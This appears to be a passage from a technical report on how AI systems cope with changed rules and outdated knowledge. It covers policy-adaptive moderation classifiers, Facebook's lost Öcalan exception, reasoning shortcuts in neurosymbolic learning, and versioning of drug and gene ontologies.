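where z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the two answers, and a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. The researchers designed a separate set of 52 narrow categories for the test and used different language models to write the examples. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3 per cent, close to the 94.1 per cent of a model nearly seven times its size.

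The test keeps the question fixed and varies the text. For the question about physical violence, for example, one text describes an assault and the other a kidnapping. This checks whether the model can distinguish neighbouring categories. But the test never reverses the rule for the same text, so a model could do well and still forbid a text after the platform had decided to allow it. The model also answers only one question at a time, so checking a post against a policy with 30 rules takes 30 runs.

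*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for Roblox, a gaming platform whose 25 moderation categories include unusual ones such as asking for donations. The model reached an F1 of 79.6 per cent on 2,872 examples that experts labelled under these categories. The researchers made part of the training data by having a language model write examples of violations from Roblox's policy document. Without these and other synthetic examples, F1 fell to 20.3 per cent.

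That drop suggests the model learned Roblox's categories mainly from training examples, not from the definitions it reads at run time. The platform might still have to generate examples and retrain the model for a new category. However, the test never changes a rule, and some categories have five or fewer examples, which is too few to judge.

### Naming the correct rule

A moderation system should also identify the rule that a post broke. Otherwise the user can't appeal properly, and the platform can't tell whether a correct decision came from the new rule or an old one. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, each with three versions of a policy, and asked for the complete set of violated rules. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, got the set exactly right in 54.0 per cent of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3 per cent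 when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, and to 12.9 per cent when the policy used invented concepts that the models could not have seen in training.

Exact agreement is a strict standard because each policy has about 20 rules. A model that judged each rule independently with 97 per cent accuracy would get all 20 right only 54 per cent of the time. Real policies also rarely consist of invented concepts, and models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better. The fall from 54 to 35 per cent is more relevant to a platform, because real moderation rules have many exceptions.

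One possible cause is that models only skim the policy. *LPG* (2026) reports that classifiers tend to do this when they reason freely, and fall back on what they learned in training. To fix this, it has the model follow a fixed sequence of steps to select the relevant rules and assess each one.

Reading the policy at run time therefore shortens the delay after a rule change but doesn't guarantee that the new decisions will be correct. It works best for rules that resemble those in the training data. A platform that adds a new ban will probably miss a substantial share of violations until it has tested the rule and, if necessary, added examples.

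### Retrieving decided cases

A third approach stores earlier decisions as a library of cases and judges each new post by the most similar ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built such a system, CaseLaw, for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts the suspicious passages from a post, along with its main claim, topic and type of expression.
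2. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the 16 stored cases with the most similar numbers.
3. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the post. Every case has its own threshold, which is higher for cases whose risk is only implied.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, a person reviews the post.

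When a rule changes, moderators search the library for affected cases by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, then relabel those cases without changing the two models.

The researchers collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk, and kept 5,000 for testing. A policy change then introduced four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of one individual, and 10,000 of the posts received new labels. A fine-tuned classifier's average recall fell from 76.6 to 65.6 per cent, and its precision fell by a similar amount. The formula from the invented example gives nearly the same drop, from 77 to 66 per cent accuracy, if a fifth of the labels are reversed. CaseLaw's recall fell only from 83.9 to 82.8 per cent.

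This comparison favours CaseLaw because its library contained the revised labels. The experiment shows that an updated library beats an outdated classifier. Lu and colleagues don't report how the classifier would have done after retraining on the same labels, so we can't conclude that retrieval is better than retraining. The exemptions only lowered the risk level of posts, so the experiment also doesn't test a new ban.

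CaseLaw avoids retraining, but people still have to relabel cases. Its library held 40,000 cases, about 8,000 of which would need new labels if the changes were evenly distributed. A smaller library would reduce this work but lead to worse decisions. The average F1 was 64.0 per cent with 1,000 cases and 83.8 per cent with the full library. Results were also worse when the library had many near-duplicates or too few cases for one label.

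The vote can still produce the right label when moderators miss some cases. Suppose 15 cases vote on a post, and all of them should have received a new label. If moderators had an 80 per cent chance of finding each case, the new label would win 99.6 per cent of the time, but at 60 per cent it would win only 79 per cent. In practice the missed cases would cluster, because a search that misses one unusual phrase will miss it in every similar case. A platform should therefore test some posts with unusual wording after each update.

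### What fixed categories still offer

A classifier with fixed categories is usually faster. Bai and colleagues report that their model takes 7.28 seconds per item when it reasons about every rule and 0.43 seconds when it answers directly. A platform with 100 million posts a day would need about 8,400 copies of the model running constantly in the first case and about 500 in the second. A mixed mode, which reasons only when the first answer is uncertain, takes 0.67 seconds and keeps most of the gain in accuracy. But just after a rule change, this mode may skip the reasoning because the model is confident in an answer that reflects the old rule.

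Fixed categories also make decisions more predictable, though not necessarily more accurate. A conventional classifier gives the same post the same score every time, whereas a language model that writes out its answer may not. When Lu and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to summarise posts five times with the same instructions, the five most similar cases changed for 12 per cent of the safe posts and 8 per cent of the others. With their own fixed extraction model, none changed.

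Stable categories also allow comparisons over time. In January 2025 Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct and cut back automatic detection of less serious violations. According to its integrity report for the first quarter, enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half from the previous quarter, while bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of content views to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Because Meta changed its rules and its enforcement together, these figures don't isolate the effect of either change.

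A platform can distinguish changes in its rules from changes in what users post by having moderators label the same random sample under both the old and the new rules. Suppose 3.0 per cent of sampled posts were labelled hateful before the rules changed, and a later sample has 2.4 per cent under the new rules but 3.3 per cent under the old ones. The published figure would fall even though users were posting more of what the platform used to forbid. A small classifier that still applies the old categories could continue the old series of figures, even if it no longer decided which posts to remove.

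### The lost Öcalan exception

A rule change can also fail because a rule gets lost. Facebook had listed Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), as a dangerous individual, which barred users from supporting him. In 2017 the company wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of listed people. It failed to transfer this guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018.

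In January 2021 an Instagram user posted a picture of Öcalan and invited people to discuss his solitary confinement. A moderator removed the post. Facebook discovered that the guidance was missing only after the Oversight Board had selected the case for review, and it restored the post that April. By then moderators had worked without the exception for about three years.

Losing the guidance could also have affected automated decisions. If moderators wrongly removed posts about Öcalan's imprisonment and engineers trained a classifier on those removals, the classifier would have learned a rule that Facebook never intended. Restoring the guidance for moderators would not have corrected the classifier. The Oversight Board therefore advised Facebook to check its classifiers, exclude the mistaken removals from their training data where necessary, and add examples that reflected the exception.

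### Tests for every rule change

Facebook could have caught the loss of its Öcalan exception in 2018 by running one saved post about his imprisonment, marked "allowed", through the new review system. A platform should keep such posts for every rule and exception, including unpublished ones like the exception Meta later made for Syria's president. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) breaks moderation policies into four parts that these posts could also cover: observable content, context that changes how to judge it, rules that shift a threshold, and rules that override others. The Öcalan exception is an override, so testing only the general ban would not reveal that it was missing.

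| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | A post criticises Öcalan's solitary confinement. | The system allows it and names the prison-conditions exception. |
| Limit of the exception | The same post also praises a PKK attack. | The system removes it and names the ban on support. |
| Reversal | The first post appears under a test policy without the exception. | The decision changes. |
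| Other cases | A similar post concerns another listed prisoner. | The exception still applies. |
| New language | The post uses a nickname for Öcalan. | The decision is the same as with his full name. |
| Wording and order | The policy has the same rules in different words and a different order. | No decision changes. |
| Unrelated posts | A random sample contains posts that the new rule shouldn't affect. | Any changes have an explanation. |

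The policy team should write down the expected results before anyone runs the tests. Engineers should keep the test posts out of the training data and the case library, since a system could otherwise pass by recognising them. They should test each new ban with more than one post. If a model misses 43 per cent of newly forbidden posts, as SingGuard did, it will probably catch a single test post, but it will miss at least one of ten posts 99.6 per cent of the time. If the failure rate is 5 per cent, the platform needs 59 posts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a miss, as in the test of a sanctions list.

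The tests must cover human reviewers and appeals as well as the classifier, because the Öcalan exception disappeared from the reviewers' guidance. Before moving to new software, the platform should also give every rule and exception an identifier and compare the old system's list with the new one's, as a bank can compare its sanctions entries with the official file. If a new rule fails the tests, the platform can send the affected posts to trained reviewers until it corrects the system.

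## What neurosymbolic systems lose when their knowledge is out of date

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with written rules or facts, which it uses to compute each answer and often to train the network. An outdated rule can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when the network reads the input correctly. Training with that rule can also teach the network to misread the input, and the network will keep doing so after someone corrects the rule, unless it is retrained.

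### How rules enter the answer

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the usual design. A network first estimates concepts, which are readable properties of the input, such as "pedestrian" or "red light" in a dashcam image. The written knowledge, K, then determines which combinations of concepts are possible and what answer follows from each. For an input x, a combination of concepts c and an answer y,

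p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which c and y together satisfy K

where Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Suppose K requires a car to stop if, and only if, there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats them as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The training data usually contain only the final answers, here "stop" or "go", because labelling every concept is expensive.

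Some systems apply K in this way to every prediction. Others use K only during training, as a penalty called the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced:

L = −ln Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that satisfies K

The penalty is zero when the network puts all its probability on permitted combinations. After training, the network answers alone, without consulting K.

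### What the rules are meant to buy

Built-in knowledge is also expected to reduce the amount of labelled data a network needs. Xu and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using the single rule that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits. With 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. A general penalty for uncertain predictions reached 96.3 per cent, so most of the gain didn't depend on the logic. When all the images were labelled, the semantic loss made almost no difference. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still lists data efficiency among the substantial benefits of built-in knowledge.

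These results suggest that K matters most when labels are scarce, which is also when there is the least evidence to counteract an error in K. If an eleventh symbol appeared among the unlabelled images, the rule about ten digits would push the network to classify it confidently as one of the ten.

Designers also want consistent outputs. A system that applies K to every prediction can give forbidden outputs a probability of exactly zero, even for unusual inputs. A system trained with the semantic loss can't guarantee this, because it uses K only during training.

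The concepts are also supposed to let people read and correct the system's reasons. In *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), researchers gave a model feedback on the concepts it used to explain its classifications. The model had been much less accurate on test images than on validation images, but after the feedback its test accuracy was nearly perfect. A single general rule also helped, so the user didn't have to correct explanations one image at a time.

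### A correct reading that an old rule forbids

*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) opens with a parable about a system that correctly recognises a white raven. Its makers object that ravens are black, and after further training it reports only black ravens. In the parable, the system's training loss falls from 1.6 to 0.8 while its perception gets worse.

The same can happen with a rule that used to be true. Suppose a hospital's system photographs medicine packages and records the drug and its form. Somebody wrote the rule "varenicline comes only as tablets" before the nasal spray existed. The spray entered the smoking-cessation value set without review, but this rule excludes it. The table shows an invented case in which the package contains the spray.

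| Combination | Network's reading | Answer under the old rule | Reading after one training step | Reading after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline, nasal spray (correct) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Varenicline, tablet | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Another drug, nasal spray | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The rule removes the correct combination and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.30, which turns a correct reading into a wrong answer. A better network doesn't help, because the answer depends only on the ratio between the two remaining probabilities. With a reading of 0.97, 0.025 and 0.005, the system would report tablets with a probability of 0.83. If 3 per cent of all packages contain the spray, the system can't exceed 97 per cent accuracy, however much data the hospital collects.

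The system's confidence also becomes misleading. A user who sees 0.67 for tablets can't tell that the network gave tablets only 0.20. The discarded 0.70 is a useful sign that the rule doesn't match the package, but it disappears when the system divides by 0.30. A designer could record it and have the system abstain when the discarded share is large.

The last two columns show what happens if the hospital uses the rule in training. The semantic loss for this package is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. Suppose the network computes its probabilities with a softmax over one score per combination. The gradient of the loss is then +0.70 for the score of the correct combination, −0.47 for varenicline tablets and −0.23 for the other drug. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it lowers the score of the correct combination and raises the scores of both wrong ones, with the largest increase for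 tablets, the more likely error. After two steps of size 1, the network itself ranks tablets first.

Correct labels reduce the damage without removing it. If a package has the right label and the semantic loss has weight w, the total loss is

−ln p − w ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the correct combination. The total is smallest at p = 1/(1 + w). With equal weights, the network would settle at 0.50 for a package that it could otherwise have learned to recognise with near certainty.

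### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can learn wrong concepts even when K is correct. In the driving example, both pedestrians and red lights mean "stop", so a network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still gives the right answer. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports and β(c) the answer that K derives from c. In the simplest case, where the network always reports the same combination for the same g, a reasoning shortcut is a mapping α for which

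α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Two concepts have four possible combinations, three of which lead to "stop". For each of these three, the network can output any of the three and still answer correctly, so 3³ = 27 mappings give perfect answers. One has the right concepts and the other 26 are shortcuts. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them, because they all give the same answers.

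The design of the network can reduce the number of possible shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues consider a task in which a network must determine whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both digits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it instead reads each digit separately, using the same method for both, only one remains, in which it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

This theory assumes that K agrees with the training answers. Marconato and colleagues state that all the theoretical work on shortcuts they review makes this assumption. The conclusions here about an outdated K are therefore inferences from the definitions, not theorems of theirs.

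Suppose the law changes so that drivers may go at a red light if a green arrow is lit, but nobody updates K. Engineers then train the system on recordings of lawful driving. Write β_old for the answers that follow from the old rule and β_new for the correct ones. To fit the recordings, the network needs

β_old(α(g)) = β_new(g)

for every g in the data. A network with the right concepts has α(g) = g and fails wherever the two rules differ. At a red light with a green arrow, the only way to reach "go" through the old rule is to report that there is no red light. When K is correct, the right concepts are at least one of the perfect solutions. With current answers and an outdated K, every perfect solution contains wrong concepts, so better training makes the problem worse.

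If the training answers are as old as the knowledge K, they agree with it, and the network can still learn the right concepts. The system then makes errors on the road, but someone can correct them by updating the outdated rule in K.

### Trained systems that invented facts

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment with incomplete programs, which comes close to this situation. The paper compares two ways of connecting a network to a program. In the first, researchers trained the network through the program, using only the final answers as the training signal. In the second, they prompted a large general-purpose model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the facts, then ran the program on them without further training.

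One task was to work out how two people in a short text were related. In one example, the prompted model extracted the right facts, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer. The trained system reached the correct answer by inventing the fact that "Benjamin is the son of Timothy".

The researchers found that when only the trained system answered correctly, it had usually relied on false facts. Its facts were true in none of these cases for family relations, 14 per cent for questions about pictures of simple objects and 16 per cent for identifying plants from their leaves.

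The percentages look worse than the system's overall record because they leave out every case that both systems answered correctly. On family relations, the trained system was also 39 percentage points less accurate than the prompted one, so cases where it alone was right were the exception. The leaf result depends on how people judged photographs, and they often disagreed about features such as texture. The paper argues for prompted models, and its comparison was chosen with that case in mind. Still, the Benjamin example shows that a network can learn false facts to make up for a gap in the rules, and an outdated rule leaves the same kind of gap.

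### Finding and removing shortcuts

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, developed a program that searches for shortcuts before the network is trained. It takes the rules and the intended meaning of each network output, then looks for other meanings that satisfy the rules. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require two pairs of outputs to add up to 3 each. Eight assignments of digits satisfy these rules, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts. Fixing the meaning of two well-chosen outputs leaves only the intended assignment.

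Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair from a given list of possible additions is NP-hard. No known method solves any of these problems efficiently in every case. On eight standard test tasks, the search still took about half a second or less, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

Repair was less reliable than detection. The researchers' method finds a shortcut, fixes one output to its intended concept and repeats the search. It removed all shortcuts in six of the eight tasks, and choosing which outputs to fix at random worked in a seventh. For a driving task with 21 outputs, the method had to add 21 fixed meanings. A designer would then need to label practically every concept, which is the work the rules were supposed to avoid.

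The program also assumes that the intended meanings satisfy the rules. If they don't, it reports an error and stops. When K is outdated, this error is the most useful result. A tester could supply a few recent cases with correct concepts and answers, such as a red light with a green arrow and the answer "go". If a case contradicted the rules, the tester could find the old rule before training hid it. The test would miss any change that the cases didn't include.

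Labels for a few concepts can also prevent shortcuts. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained networks to compare each new input with labelled examples of the concepts. With one example per concept, the F1 score for concepts rose from 4 to 96 per cent on a task with handwritten digits and from 25 to 94 per cent on one with geometric figures. Their count of the remaining shortcuts again assumes that K is correct. With an outdated K, labelled red lights should make it harder for the network to classify a red light as absent. The system would then give more wrong answers at green arrows, but engineers could see those errors and trace them to the rule.

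### Measuring which parts of an ontology do harm

Some systems use an ontology as a source of similarity between categories instead of a strict rule. For example, a model may learn about a rare disease partly from others in the same branch of the code set. Bielski, Witterauf and colleagues, in *Quantifying Domain-Application Knowledge Mismatch in Ontology-Guided Machine Learning* (2024), measured where this kind of knowledge makes predictions worse. They compared a model that used an ontology with one that didn't, separately for each concept. Their mismatch score is the share of concepts with worse results when the model uses the ontology:

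mismatch = (concepts with worse results) / (all concepts tested)

They used three image datasets and three prediction tasks based on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records with ICD-9 codes. For the medical tasks, they trained small and large models five times each on different random splits of the data. The table shows results for the image datasets and the large medical models.

| Task | Accuracy without ontology | Accuracy with ontology | Mismatch |
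|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 84.8% | 85.8% | 25.5% |
| Birds | 85.2% | 88.1% | 16.5% |
| Vegetables and fruits | 86.3% | 88.8% | 40.2% |
| Heart disease at the next visit | 79.7% | 81.3% | 20.1% |
| Diabetes at the next visit | 85.7% | 90.3% | 11.5% |
| All diagnoses at the next visit | 66.2% | 71.3% | 29.7% |

The ontology improved average accuracy in every task, so a hospital that checked only the average would have seen no problem. Small medical models gained more than large ones. For diabetes, the small model's accuracy rose from 70.3 to 89.0 per cent, with a mismatch of only 4.7 per cent.

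Chance could account for much of the mismatch, because the researchers counted any decline, however small, and reported no significance test. If an ontology had no effect, but the models with and without it differed on an average of three test images per class, about 38 per cent of the classes would still do worse with the ontology under a simple random model. For the medical tasks, the researchers also calculated the mismatch on the whole dataset, including the training records, and kept codes that appeared only three times.

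The codes with the worst results suggest some real causes. When the task was to predict all diagnoses, five of the ten worst codes concerned drugs, but ICD-9 puts them in three branches: poisoning by stimulants under injuries, self-poisoning under external causes, and cocaine dependence under mental disorders. The model therefore treated them as unrelated. Another code, for injury to "other specified" nerves, belonged to a broad catch-all category whose members may have little in common.

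None of this means that ICD-9 was outdated, because a classification can be correct and current but still unsuitable for a particular prediction. To measure the effect of the hierarchy's age, researchers could train the same model with an old edition and with the current one, then compare the results for each code on recent patients. They would also need to repeat the training with the same edition to see how many codes get worse by chance.

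### Experiments that damage the knowledge on purpose

Bielski and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same medical method in which completely randomising the ontology could reduce overall performance. Real ontologies go out of date in a few places at a time, so experiments that damage only part of the ontology are more informative.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tests a system on a task that involves adding handwritten digits. The system treats some rules as preferences that evidence can outweigh. When the researchers removed rules about the order and parity of the digits, the F1 score for the final answers hardly changed, from 0.988 to 0.986, but the score for the concepts fell from 0.50 to 0.21, a loss that testing only the answers would have missed.

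Deleting rules at random made the concepts gradually worse. The researchers also added a false rule that rewarded a shortcut, and they describe this as the main way their method fails. A deleted rule resembles a category missing from an ontology, while a false rule is closer to a rule that used to be true. But the researchers designed their false rule to mislead the system, so an ordinary outdated rule may do less harm or affect only a few cases.

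*Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) tested noise in the facts that a system passes to its rules, but left the rules intact. Performance stayed steady at first, then dropped sharply between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for two arithmetic operations and between 0.7 and 0.8 for a third. This tolerance probably doesn't extend to outdated rules, because random errors can partly cancel out, while an outdated rule causes the same error every time.

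Research on AI agents offers a better model for testing the effects of outdated knowledge. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) presents StaleWorld, a test that changes databases without telling the agent, so that reusing an old procedure can alter the wrong records. It includes equally difficult tasks in which nothing has changed, so researchers can separate the effect of the change from ordinary errors. StaleWorld tests an agent's memory rather than a set of logical rules, but the same design would suit a neurosymbolic system.

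### Explanations, corrections and guarantees

Outdated knowledge also makes the system's readable explanations unreliable. At a red light with a green arrow, the system trained with the old rule would explain "go" by reporting that there was no red light. This explanation is consistent with K and leads to the right action, but it is false. A person who checked only whether the explanation supported the action would accept it.

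Human corrections can make the result worse. If a nurse sees "varenicline, tablet" and correctly changes the form to "nasal spray", the system reports "another drug" with a probability of 1, because the old rule allows a nasal spray only with "another drug". If the nurse then changes the drug back to varenicline, no permitted combination remains and the formula has no answer. In the driving example, correcting "no red light" to "red light" changes a correct "go" into a wrong "stop". Users who see this may well stop correcting the concepts.

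Formal guarantees hold only relative to K. A system with a strict rule layer can guarantee that every output satisfies K, but if K is wrong about a case, the system is guaranteed to get that case wrong. A proof of a property such as "the car always stops for a pedestrian" also relies on the network to define "pedestrian". If the network has confused pedestrians with red lights, the proof can be valid although the car is unsafe. Certificates should therefore name the edition of K and describe separate tests of the network's concepts, and engineers need to repeat the proof when K or the concepts change.

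### When editing the rules is enough

Supporters of neurosymbolic systems have a strong reply to these objections: people can read a written rule, find the mistake and correct it. According to van Krieken, designers can add knowledge to the symbolic part without large amounts of data or expensive retraining. *GraphMERT* (2025) similarly says that people can inspect and update the facts in a knowledge graph directly. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that somebody has to keep doing this work throughout the system's life, and that experts' knowledge is expensive to collect and may itself be biased.

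Editing a neurosymbolic system's rules works well when an official decision changes what follows from a concept but not the concept itself. The new US codes for plantar fasciitis are an example. If a network recognises the condition in a doctor's notes and a separate rule assigns the code, a hospital can edit the rule on the day the codes change. A network that predicts codes directly would need new labels and retraining.

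Editing an outdated rule is not enough to correct the system if the network learned its concepts through that rule. In the medicine example, deleting the rule before any training restores the correct reading of 0.70. After two training steps with the rule, the network itself gives tablets 0.54, so the system still reports tablets after the rule is deleted.

| How the system used K | Effect of correcting K |
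|---|---|
| The network learned from labelled concepts, and K applies only to its predictions | The next prediction uses the new rule and the concepts are unaffected |
| The network learned through K while K was correct | The correction works if the concepts are right, but it can expose shortcuts |
| The network learned through K after the world had changed | Wrong concepts remain until somebody retrains the network |
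| K served only as a penalty during training | Nothing changes until somebody retrains the network |

Marconato and colleagues give an example of a correction that exposes a shortcut. A network has learned to confuse pedestrians with red lights, which causes no errors under the ordinary traffic rule. Engineers then install the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The new rule is correct, but the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

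Somebody can add a new concept such as "green arrow" to K in a minute, but the network has no output for green arrows and needs examples to learn one. Even after training, old errors can spread. In another example, Marconato and colleagues add a rule about stop signs to a network with the same confusion, and warn that further training may lead it to treat stop signs and red lights as one concept.

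Before relying on an edited rule, engineers should directly test the concepts it uses on labelled examples. These should include cases where the old and new rules disagree, because a system with wrong concepts can still give the right answer where the rules agree.

### Comparison with a purely learned system

A purely learned system has no written rule to overrule a correct reading. If its training data include the nasal spray, it can report the spray with a probability of 0.70 or more. But its training labels may be just as outdated as K. If the hospital's staff had recorded every spray as a tablet because their software offered no other choice, the network would learn to label sprays as tablets.

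*Epistemic Memory* (2025) argues that symbolic and neural systems are both built on the assumption that meanings stay stable after learning, and that neither generally has a way to detect when those meanings need revision. An engineer can look for outdated categories in a written code list by comparing it line by line with the current official edition, but has to test cases to find them in a neural network, which has no corresponding lines to check.

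Learning the rules from data doesn't remove the risk of shortcuts either. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies systems that learn both the concepts and the rules connecting them to the answer. In one example, a system must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can get all the training answers right by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second from the first, but this method fails on all the missing pairs. In the paper's experiments, methods that reduce shortcuts under fixed rules often didn't help when the system also learned the rules.

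A written rule is clearly better than a learned system at handling a change made by official decision, provided that the network's concepts are sound. A learned system with recent and accurate labels can adapt sooner to a change in the world that nobody has written down yet. Without those labels, it has no advantage and also lacks a rule that somebody could correct.

In the prompted systems that Stein and colleagues favour, a general-purpose model extracts the facts and the program applies the rules only afterwards, so an outdated program can't train the model to extract false facts. In the family example, the prompted system extracted the right relations but reached no correct answer. A better program could have used those relations, whereas the trained system would first have had to unlearn that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Prompted models still make their own errors, and on the leaf task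 the trained system was 31 percentage points more accurate. The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed.

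## Designing AI systems whose ontology can be revised

Revising an ontology also means revising the rules, training labels and models that depend on it. Suppose a hospital's drug ontology has a single concept, D1, for varenicline. To correct the smoking-cessation alert, the next release splits D1 into D2, for the tablets that help people stop smoking, and D3, for the nasal spray that treats dry eyes.

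### One split, from new release to rollback

When the ontology team splits category D1 into D2 and D3, it retires D1 instead of deleting it and never reuses the identifier, because old records still contain it. The new release also has to record this split. Otherwise, software that compares it with the previous release will find one deletion and two unrelated additions.

The software then lists every rule, value set and mapping that uses D1, directly or through a broader class. A person has to choose what replaces D1 in each one. The alert for smokers without treatment needs only D2, while a warning about varenicline allergy needs both D2 and D3, so an automatic search-and-replace would get one of them wrong.

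A model that represents each concept as an embedding has no embedding for D2 or D3. Engineers can start both with a copy of D1's embedding, but the model can't distinguish D2 from D3 until it has trained on examples of each. If the engineers retrain all the embeddings, they must replace the whole set, because embeddings from separate training runs usually aren't comparable. Staff can relabel an old prescription as D2 or D3 if the record gives the form of the drug. Otherwise, the prescription should keep the label D1.

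The most useful tests cover patients for whom the two versions should disagree. A smoker who uses only the spray should now trigger the alert, and a smoker on tablets still shouldn't. The new version then runs alongside the old one on real records. If 12 patients use the spray that month, the alert should change for at most 12 people, and a change for anyone on tablets points to a mistake.

The hospital should release the ontology, rules, embeddings and model together. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a system in which nothing kept several AI agents on the same version of the ontology, so one agent could use an old list of factory stations while another used the new one. The paper proposes an interface that keeps each session on a single version that nobody can alter.

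To roll back, the hospital must reinstall the old software and keep the original entries. It also needs a tested mapping from D2 and D3 back to D1, because staff will already have recorded D2 and D3, which the old version doesn't recognise.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| New release | Version, author, reason, effective date, and the link from D1 to D2 and D3 |
| Comparison | The edits, and every derived statement that changed |
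| Affected rules | Each rule that used D1, its replacement, and who chose it |
| Embeddings | The ontology release and training run behind each set |
| Labels | The old label, the new one, and the evidence for the change |
| Tests | The cases and their expected results, written before the test |
| Trial run | Both outputs wherever they differ, with an explanation |
| Release | The exact versions in use and the time of the switch |
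| Rollback | The reason, the time, and the decisions made under the withdrawn version |

### How far an edit spreads

Software called a reasoner derives statements that an ontology implies. If timolol is a beta-blocker and every beta-blocker is a heart drug, the reasoner adds that timolol is a heart drug. One edit can therefore change many statements that nobody wrote. Suppose an editor moves a class with 200 narrower classes below it to a new parent, which has four broader classes above it. Each of the 201 classes gains five broader classes, which makes 1,005 new statements. The editor wrote one of them, and the reasoner derived the other 1,004. If the editor had instead added a new class with nothing below it under the same parent, the reasoner would have derived only four.

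Pernisch, Dell'Aglio and Bernstein (2021), in *Beware of the hierarchy*, measured this effect in the version histories of nine biomedical ontologies. For each pair of successive versions, they calculated

impact = (derived statements added or removed) / (edits to the ontology)

The ratio was usually around 1, but it was far higher for some updates. Nearly all the impact came from edits to the class hierarchy. The type of edit (addition, move or deletion) did not reliably predict its impact, so editors need to run the reasoner before each release.

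The measure also counts every statement equally. Splitting varenicline would change few derived statements, but one of them determines whether a smoker is offered treatment.

Knowledge graphs that language models build from documents can contain many derived statements per fact. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) built one from 300 cancer research abstracts, including 61 that journals had since retracted. Leaving out those 61 changed 506 claims taken directly from the abstracts and 5,647 derived relations, or about 11 for every changed claim. Removing a fifth of the documents is a large edit, but someone who checked only the claims would have missed most of the changes.

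### Outdated gene annotations

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what genes do and where in the cell they act. Annotations link genes to its terms. To interpret an experiment, researchers often run an enrichment analysis, which tests whether a set of genes, such as those involved in a disease, is linked to a particular term more often than chance would explain.

*Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi et al., 2016) found that 67 per cent of about 3,900 publications in 2015 referred to outdated software, which captured only 26 per cent of the biological processes and pathways that current resources identified. Many of these papers probably missed findings that were already in their data, though their conclusions weren't necessarily wrong.

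Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, repeated 104 disease analyses with editions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015. They measured agreement with the March 2015 edition as the number of terms found by both analyses divided by the number found by either. With the 2004 ontology and recent annotations, which link genes to terms, the median agreement was 0.27. With the recent ontology and old annotations, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.10 until 2010. The annotations therefore affected the results more than the terms did.

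For example, scientists had known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, but the term "response to interferon-gamma" entered the ontology only in March 2008. Until 2011, just 15 genes were annotated with the term, and only two of them were among the 967 genes in the researchers' influenza data. In 2012 the number of annotated genes rose to 87, and the term became statistically significant for the first time. Adding the term had little effect for four years because most of the relevant genes had not yet been annotated with it.

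The agreement score may overstate the problem because it does not count a match when a closely related term replaces the original. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes an earlier study in which results were surprisingly stable once similar terms counted as matches. Counting similar terms would not have helped with influenza, where no term for immune processes or responses to a stimulus was significant before 2011.

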